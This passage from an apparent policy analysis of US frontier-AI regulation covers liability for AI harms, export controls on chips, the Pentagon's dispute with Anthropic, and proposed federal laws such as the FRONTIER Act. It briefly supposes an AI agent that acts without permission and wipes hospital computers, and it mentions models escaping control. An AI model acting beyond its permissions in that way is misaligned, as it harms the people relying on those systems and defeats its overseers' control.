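| Strict liability | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under SB 3444, the hospitals and their insurers would bear the whole loss. That could change if most of the $1.5 billion were income from cancelled operations. Lost income might not count as damage to property rights, so the harm might fall below the $1 billion threshold, and the liability shield would then not apply. But the hospitals might still not recover much, because negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses.

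Amodei's rule would make the developer pay despite the reports it had published. If the software company had given the agent far more access than it needed, a jury might find the company 40% responsible. The developer would then owe $900 million and the software company would owe $600 million, though the software company might not have that much money.

The developer would not be liable under the recklessness standard that Hawley described in September, but the hospitals could probably still sue for ordinary negligence, since he proposed to add to existing law rather than replace it. The bill he introduced would probably make the developer pay. The developer's own safety report might provide the evidence, because developers commonly publish the results of hacking tests. A report that the agent was good at hacking would help to prove that the developer had reason to know of the danger.

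Strict liability would make the developer pay even if it had run every sensible test. Lawmakers have applied this rule to a new technology before, in the early days of aviation, according to a *New York Times* editorial reprinted in DT Next's *Product liability*.

### Should compliance protect a company from suit?

A careful developer already owes nothing under negligence law, so a shield like SB 3444's mostly helps careless ones. The bill's supporters can reply that courts make mistakes. A jury that has just heard about a disaster may find that a sensible decision was careless, and even a company that wins has to pay its lawyers. With a clear rule, developers would know in advance what they have to do.

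Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, doubts that court decisions would produce such a rule. In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*, he imagines a man who finds a spring whose water gives people full human intelligence, and asks whether the man should be liable for everything his customers do with it. Ball thinks he should not be, if there is to be a "cognition industry". This is a good argument against making developers pay for every misuse, but courts applying negligence law are already reluctant to do that.

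Ball also points out in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that America has often limited liability for valuable technologies, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and the internet. But the government authorised the vaccines before use and set up a fund for people they injured. Rocket companies need a federal licence and insurance against harm to the public. Internet companies got broad protection with few conditions, and Blackburn's draft would repeal it. SB 3444 is closest to the internet precedent because it required neither government approval nor insurance.

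Free speech is another reason to limit liability. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the civil liberties group FIRE, describes two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide that wrongly listed a species as safe. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because authors might otherwise stop writing about anything risky. FIRE expects AI companies to respond similarly to broad liability, by making chatbots refuse to answer useful questions about medicine or household chemicals. This argument supports protecting some kinds of information, whether or not the developer has filed its safety reports, but not an agent that wipes a hospital's computers. FIRE accepts that the First Amendment may apply differently when AI acts rather than informs.

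The main argument against a compliance defence is that it gives companies no reason to do more than the law requires. Suppose a statute requires $10 million of tests, and a developer's engineers know of an extra safeguard that would cost $5 million and prevent $40 million of expected harm. Under negligence, the developer may have to pay for the harm if it leaves out the safeguard, so it should spend the $5 million. If complying with the statute protects it from liability, it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. An article from the Institute for Law & AI likewise argues for liability over fixed rules because liability draws on what companies know.

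American courts have long held that following industry custom does not always protect a company from liability. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided if they had had working radios to hear the forecast. The owner argued that most tugs did not carry them. A federal appeals court still found the tugs unseaworthy, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) applies this principle to AI and adds that courts may use voluntary safety standards to decide what is reasonable. A liability shield that protected a developer for following a protocol it wrote itself would reverse the principle.

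SB 3444 would have given developers another reason not to look for dangers, since a developer that found one and released its model anyway might be reckless and lose the shield. The bill required developers to describe their tests but not to run any particular test, so a company could leave out the ones most likely to reveal dangers. Another benefit of lawsuits is that they make companies hand over internal documents, which a shield that ended a case early would keep secret.

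A better bargain would require more of developers and give them less protection. For example, a developer could agree to inspection by a government-authorised private body, which would check whether the developer had met a higher standard of care than negligence law requires. In return, the developer could not be sued over what users did with its model, but could still be sued over the behaviour of its own agents. This might persuade a cautious company to accept oversight that Congress has not made compulsory. It would work only if developers could not choose a lenient inspector.

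A medical device maker's protection from lawsuits can depend on how thoroughly the FDA reviewed the device. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a high-risk device blocks most state lawsuits over its safety. In 1996 it had refused to give the same protection to devices that entered the market because they were similar to an older product. The full review examined whether the device was safe and took the FDA about 1,200 hours on average, while the similarity review did not examine safety and took about 20.

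By that standard, publishing a protocol should earn a developer no protection. The federal test in OpenAI's blueprint shouldn't either, because CAISI would not decide whether a model was safe enough to release. The agency Amodei proposes, which would set safeguards for each level of capability and check that they worked, would come closer to having already done the court's job. But AI tests are much less reliable than heart valve tests, so Amodei has good reason to reject a compliance defence even under his own system.

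California's SB 813 lets the jury hear about audits without treating them as conclusive. Congress could treat compliance with a federal safety law the same way. The developer in the hospital case could then tell the jury about everything it had published, and the hospitals could ask why it never tested what its agent would do when it lacked permission.

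## How is national security used to argue both for and against regulation?

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation both appeal to national security, and both believe that frontier AI will greatly affect the balance of power between the United States and China. Supporters conclude that the government must be able to inspect and protect the models, while opponents conclude that American companies must build them as fast as they can.

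### The argument for a government role

Amodei's June essay and OpenAI's blueprint share most of an argument that runs as follows:

1. Frontier models can help attackers break into computers, and may soon help them make biological weapons.
2. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets those abilities.
3. Only the government has the classified knowledge to test for some of these dangers.
4. So the government needs access to the models and authority over how companies protect them.

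The best evidence for the first step comes from hacking, namely Mythos and the 2025 campaign in which Chinese-linked hackers used Claude. Amodei writes only that biological risks "may soon follow". He thinks severe ones could be much harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. A software company can often repair a flaw within days, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

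The second step matters because weights are easy to carry. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief gets the model without paying to train it and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The thief can also get around chip controls, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on people outside the company, so companies will probably spend too little on security unless the law requires more. Amodei wants compulsory security standards, regular tests by hired hackers and joint work with the government against the most capable thieves. OpenAI's blueprint also calls for protection against a company's own staff.

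The third step is strongest for nuclear weapons, because testers can't tell whether a model would help someone build a bomb unless they know which answers are correct, and many of those answers are secret. OpenAI therefore wants CAISI to have classified computers, along with staff and data from the agencies that work on weapons. The step is weaker for hacking, where private companies have much of the expertise.

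Supporters of compulsory access have to show not only that the government needs to test companies' models but also that voluntary cooperation can fail, because companies already let the government test their models voluntarily. Cooperation can fail on the government's side too. After Trump told agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, sent the company stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

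The government could require testing without having the power to block models. OpenAI accepts most of this argument but would still let developers decide what to release. Its blueprint would instead bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. This would directly protect only the government's own computers, but it would give developers that want federal customers a reason to submit to testing.

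### The argument for speed

In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and concluded that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". On December 3, 2026, he signed a law to speed up permits for energy projects and data centres, and presented it as a way to compete with China. He complained that China had opened 11 nuclear power plants in four years while the United States had built one, according to the Associated Press article *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*.

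The argument against regulation is that American safety rules bind only American companies. If the rules slow those companies enough, Chinese developers will overtake them, and the most powerful models will belong to a government that Congress cannot regulate. In that case, the rules could leave the world less safe.

Amodei accepts most of this argument. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But he disagrees with the administration about how to keep the American lead and how much of it to give up for safety.

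The argument about competition with China is also stronger against some rules than others. A long halt to training would help China catch up. Protecting model weights also slows developers somewhat, and was one reason for Anthropic's training delay. But a company that builds a model quickly could lose the weights to a spy, giving Chinese rivals a model they would otherwise have had to build themselves.

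### How large is the American lead?

Sacks estimates that Chinese companies are six to nine months behind. His figure is only an estimate, but it is useful to compare it with the delays that regulation might cause.

A single 30-day review would use up at most a month of the United States' lead over China. Gould and Bostock estimated that a 60-day wait before using each new model in AI research would delay superintelligence by about four months in total. Even if Chinese developers did not slow down at all, the United States would still be two to five months ahead. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September would exceed the lead. Competition with China is therefore a fairly weak argument against testing before release, but a strong one against a long slowdown by the United States alone.

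This arithmetic is right only if Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, and it probably does. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation helps a developer with fewer chips stay close to the leaders, and it requires little more than customer accounts, which chip controls do not affect. If American developers released their models later, companies that rely on distillation would have to wait too, so the United States would lose less of its lead than it would by simple subtraction. How much less depends on how far Chinese developers rely on distillation, which outsiders can't easily tell.

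The effect of chip controls is also uncertain. Amodei calls them "a major contributor" to the American lead but gives no figure. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but they could apparently get around the controls by renting the chips in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies may also have acquired advanced Nvidia chips through their foreign subsidiaries.

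Chinese companies stayed months behind even with rented chips. This could mean that tighter controls would widen the US lead, or that chips are not what holds these companies back. The first reading seems more likely because training a frontier model takes so much computing power, but the evidence so far does not rule out the second.

### Can export controls buy time for caution?

Amodei answers the China argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that if democracies deny chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies for a few years, they gain a buffer in which to build powerful AI more carefully. If the US lead were eight months, for example, and tighter controls extended it to 20, American companies could spend a year on safety and still be eight months ahead.

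One objection is that export controls do not require developers to spend the extra months on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic would still be competing with each other, so each would have the same reason as before to use them to go faster. Amodei's argument therefore works only if a domestic law also slows every American developer.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that export controls push China to build its own chip industry. If he is right, the United States gains time but will lose influence once China no longer needs American chips. Amodei would respond by denying China chipmaking equipment as well. That would help only if the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of this equipment, cooperated.

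Controls might also make it harder to reach the agreement with China that Amodei wants. His precedent is the first SALT treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972, when it had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. China may not want to agree to a freeze while it is behind. On the other hand, American negotiators could offer to relax the controls in exchange for concessions.

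None of this refutes Amodei's reply, but it makes a buffer of several months easier to believe in than one of several years.

### The November rule on renting chips

A Commerce Department rule that restricts renting out chips, which officials call remote access, took effect on November 19, 2026. It covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea and certain other countries. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give these companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

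This limit is low. At a thousand trillion operations a second per chip, 750 chips would need more than four years to reach the state acts' threshold for a frontier model. But the rule counts chips only within one data centre or a group of centres that works as a unit, so a Chinese company could presumably rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected centres. It would struggle to train one very large model that way but could still serve customers or run many smaller experiments.

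The rule puts demanding duties on companies that sell or hold the chips:

- Exporters have to find out who owns a data centre's customers. If the centre won't provide enough information, the Commerce Department presumes that the exporter knew of a violation.
- An operator that already has the chips may need a licence if it takes on a Chinese customer. Operators already supplying significant computing power to such companies have 90 days to get one.
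- Exporters need a licence for any shipment of certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the purpose, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports.

There is an exception for systems that only recommend products or content to users.

Part of the Commerce Department's rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive a lawsuit. The department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether the department has the power to impose everything in the rule.

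### The chip bills in the defence package

Congress may soon go further. Three bills are due to be added to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last committee chairman whose approval the bills needed agreed on December 3 to include them. Both chambers still have to pass the final text.

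| Bill | What it would do | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict remote access | The ban could end after 18 months |
| Match Act | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and impose American controls abroad after a period of negotiation | Companies could still service restricted machines with American permission |
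| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Smugglers might defeat the tracking |

The House version of the Overwatch bill originally gave Congress 30 days to block a chip licence through a joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). That would have been a weak check, because a joint resolution needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and the president's own officials would have wanted to grant the licence.

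Nvidia and other companies had objected that chip tracking was untested and might be technically impossible. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips. This makes the objection look exaggerated, though it does not prove that tracking will stop determined smugglers.

Amodei endorsed the Match and Overwatch bills in June, and OpenAI's blueprint calls for stronger export controls in general. The White House has been more ambivalent. It contributed the Overwatch bill's provisions on overseas data centres but had not endorsed any of the three bills by early November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). A year earlier it had backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. Much of the recent momentum comes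 from the scandal over Huang's affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, and from the Democrats' victory in the midterms (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), neither of which changed how much chips matter to Chinese developers.

### Where the administration regulates firmly

The November rule applies worldwide, runs to 132 pages and makes companies investigate who owns their customers. That is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of burdensome regulation. The contrast is even sharper in a January 2026 rule that made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Under that rule, the Commerce Department considers applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them, but only if the exporter meets conditions that include testing by an independent party in the United States, according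 to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The administration does not require an outside test before an American company releases a model that can break into power stations.

A defender of the administration could reply that export rules restrict sales to a rival, whereas safety rules slow American developers. That distinction is fair for chips, but it does not cover the June letter to Anthropic, which cut off American customers as well.

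The Trump administration also abandoned a published rule on exporting models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that officials would presume approval for 18 allied destinations and refusal for the rest. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The June letter covered access rather than weights, so the two controls are not equivalent. But companies could see in advance which models and countries the Biden rule covered, while Anthropic had almost no warning of the letter.

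### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can also use national security powers against a company that has sold nothing to an adversary. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind.

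On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions on its use. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential.

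Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth then signed formal designations under two statutes. On March 4, a day after the designation, one of his undersecretaries told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here".

The Pentagon had a reasonable concern. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Undersecretary Emil Michael testified in writing that Anthropic had suggested officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. Commanders would not want to do that during an operation, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide how the military uses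 AI.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but a poor reason to cut Anthropic off from the federal housing regulator or to forbid a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the military. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch, and the California court agreed that it was free to choose its suppliers.

The ban also conflicts with the argument for speed. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but the Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove it. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials told an appeals court that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).

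### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, set aside one designation. The statute behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and it relied mainly on its distrust of the company. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

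On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The statute behind it covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives do not matter. He found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had dealt with Anthropic through years of the company's safety advocacy and acted only when the contract talks failed. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivery, but the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

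The majority's definition could cover every frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) suggests the definition could even cover an ordinary software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now exclude any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

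Each judge's explanation fits part of what happened. A failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon itself stopped using Claude, but not Trump's order to every other agency or Hegseth's attempt to cut off the company's unrelated business. Lin's finding of retaliation explains those actions better.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a statute aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation remains in force unless Anthropic wins.

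### Limiting political misuse

Opponents of regulation can cite this dispute as a reason not to give officials power over AI models. Supporters can reply that officials did all of this without an AI safety law, so defeating such a law would not have protected Anthropic. Both points are right. Whether a new power makes abuse more likely depends on how narrowly Congress writes it and on what happens to officials' existing powers.

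A power to block models could harm a developer much more than a procurement ban. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, but its reported valuation still rose above $900 billion after the exclusion. A company that could not release any new model would fall behind its competitors within months. An official could also use a safety law to remove safeguards, by offering to approve a model if the developer dropped its limits on military use.

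The companies propose different ways to prevent this. Amodei's June essay would limit the blocking power to the four risks in Anthropic's framework and calls for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The framework's optional limits on the agency, such as court approval, would provide some of that protection. OpenAI would give nobody the power to block, and it wants several evaluators instead of a single gatekeeper.

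A list of permitted reasons would help, because Amodei's list does not include a refusal to support autonomous weapons. But officials can redescribe a dispute to fit the list. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned of hidden biases and backdoors in Claude, although the government later conceded that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in use. Published tests with results that outside experts can reproduce would make it harder to redescribe a dispute in this way.

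Requiring a judge's approval in advance would protect a company better than a lawsuit afterwards. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing an active military conflict, and did not rule until nearly seven months after Hegseth signed it. But judges have to apply the words Congress wrote, and the result here depended largely on the verb "manipulate". A statute that let officials block any model posing an "unacceptable risk", without defining the phrase, would likewise make the result depend on how judges read it.

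None of these safeguards would have prevented the Pentagon dispute, because they apply to safety decisions and not to government purchasing. OpenAI's proposed ban on federal use of unevaluated models could give officials another way to exclude a company. If CAISI missed its deadline for testing a model, the developer could release it to the public but might still be unable to sell it to federal agencies. Congress could prevent this by allowing an evaluation from another qualified body. It could also narrow the existing power to exclude companies by limiting the supply-chain statute to hostile or deceptive conduct, which is how Henderson already reads it.

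## Would federal rules replace state rules, and what has Congress proposed?

Federal rules have not replaced the state acts on frontier AI, because Congress has passed neither safety rules for developers nor a law overriding state rules. In 2025 Republicans tried to block state AI laws without writing federal ones, and failed. Since June 2026 the main House proposals have offered developers a single set of national rules in return for accepting binding duties. The Democrats' victory in November made that deal harder to reach, and the leading bill's Democratic sponsor is now rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand.

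### Floors and ceilings

A federal law can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. From January 2027, New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Suppose Congress passes a law allowing 15 days, and a developer learns on March 1 that one of its models has escaped its control and injured someone. If the federal law is a floor, the developer must still report to New York by March 4. If it is a ceiling, New York cannot enforce its deadline and the developer has until March 16.

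A federal floor lets states keep stricter rules but does little for a company that wants one set of rules. A ceiling gives the company uniform rules, but mistakes in the federal law do more harm because no state can correct them.

### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the main budget bill. The moratorium came with no federal safety rules. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas backed a version that would have taken federal money from states that enforced AI regulations, according to Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

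In November 2025 Trump urged House Republicans to put a ban on state AI rules into the annual defence bill, as Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported. That attempt also failed. The White House and its allies then hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

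Proposals to override state AI laws became narrower as earlier ones failed. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would override state law only where it conflicts with the federal act, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* reported that in June she led talks on a package that would displace state laws only on the subjects it covered. Neither proposal has become law.

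### The December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An order cannot displace state law by itself, so this one relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. The administration promised not to target child-safety laws, but many Republicans still objected. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that "an executive order can’t block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

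The order has come closest to succeeding in Colorado. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement based on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) as saying that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits were probably not the only cause of the change, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original act in 2025, before the order existed.

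The White House also pressured legislators directly. In February 2026 it wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, then defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

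In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's original act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. New York and Illinois finished their frontier acts in 2026 despite the order, and California's remains in force. The order therefore seems to have discouraged some states without taking any power away from them.

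### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans, hire licensed auditors and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It would also give CAISI, the federal testing body, a permanent basis in law and $100 million a year for three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office.

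In return, no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. The draft defines development as what a company does before it releases a model, including deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep their general laws, their liability rules and their power to regulate how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could still displace the California, New York and Illinois acts.

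The draft would let states regulate AI models only after release, leaving them powerless over some of the riskiest ones. A state could make rules for a chatbot on sale to the public but not for the testing of an unreleased model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

One strength of the draft's three-year limit is that the duty to hire auditors would expire on the same day as the freeze on state laws. Companies that wanted to keep the freeze and safety advocates who wanted to keep the audits would both have a reason to return to Congress. But Fiefia told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

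Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the labour federation AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticised its preemption clause (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. State attorneys general and advocacy groups also sent letters in September.

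The sponsors then divided the draft among several committees. Eleven bills on subjects such as research cleared the House Science Committee in July, but the full House had not voted on any of them by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The safety rules became a separate bill.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced that bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state acts and divides developers into three tiers by size. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers listed above it in this table.

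| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan that meets federal minimum requirements; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance; register and pay a fee |
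| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the plan is adequate |

Independent verification organisations would be private bodies licensed by a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. They would examine unredacted records, interview staff and inspect systems, and report at least every six months. Each report would go to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not have it toned down first. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the organisation would then have seven days to say whether those fixes were enough.

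Unlike the state acts, the bill sets a standard for how safe a model must be. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This test is fairly permissive. Suppose a model would bring $30 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes, even if another $100 million of safety work would halve the risk. The test also doesn't depend on who gains and who loses, although the company and its customers would receive most of the benefits and a disaster could hurt anyone.

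Victims of a disaster could not sue the verification organisation for carelessly approving the model, only for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This immunity may ease the shortage of evaluators, but losing their licence would then be the main penalty for careless work.

The bill's reporting rules would fill several gaps in the state acts. Theft of model weights or loss of control would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. The definition of catastrophic risk includes expert help with a "cyber weapon", so it would probably cover the attack on the power company even if a person directed it. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation, so a company that reported an incident 30 days late could owe $30 million, far more than the state acts allow for a single violation.

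### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

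Unlike in Anthropic's October draft, the government would act first, and a court could review an order before it became final only on constitutional grounds. That suits an emergency better, but it would also let a commerce secretary with a political motive keep a model offline for more than a month before a judge could consider whether the order was justified. The developer could ask for a hearing, but the secretary's own department would hold it.

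The bill would still constrain officials more than current law did when the Commerce Department sent its June letter to Anthropic. An order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the restriction, and the secretary would have to send Congress a copy within three days. The FRONTIER Act also contains a clause much like the one critics attacked in Anthropic's draft. It would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, could presumably still use export controls.

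### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state law

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. This ban has no end date, unlike the freeze in the June draft. States could still protect children, enforce general laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules. Public Knowledge, which had criticised the June draft, supports the narrower version, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

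A company or a state could argue about whether the FRONTIER Act's ban on state laws covers duties that already exist when the bill passes. The sponsors say the ban is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois acts (Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill, says it would take precedence over "new state laws", but it is not clear what "new" means. Congress could settle this by naming the acts it wants to displace.

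More seriously, the ban covers more companies than the federal duties do. Only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report incidents to the federal government, but the ban on state reporting rules would protect anyone who builds an AI model. Read literally, the bill would not require the firm with a dangerous hacking model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations to report an incident, and would not let any state require it either. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so this gap would widen as developers learned to build capable models with less computing power.

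### The Senate talks and other proposals

In September, Reuters reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were discussing a bill of their own. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let a court block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

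Unlike the duty of care in negligence law, a federal duty could let the government act before anyone was hurt, depending on who could enforce it. In the talks, Republican leaders considered a blocking power even as Trump was saying that existing authorities were adequate. The talks have not produced a law, and in January Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda and Cruz will lose control of its Commerce Committee.

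Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, published a framework for AI legislation in October. It has no legal force, but it has mattered more since the election because she is likely to chair the committee.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas went much further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI. A ban would avoid the FRONTIER Act's awkward comparison of benefits with catastrophic risks. But officials would have to decide whether a model counts as superintelligent, preferably before a company finishes training it, and there is no agreed test. The bill has not passed and is very unlikely to become law while Trump is president.

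### After the November elections

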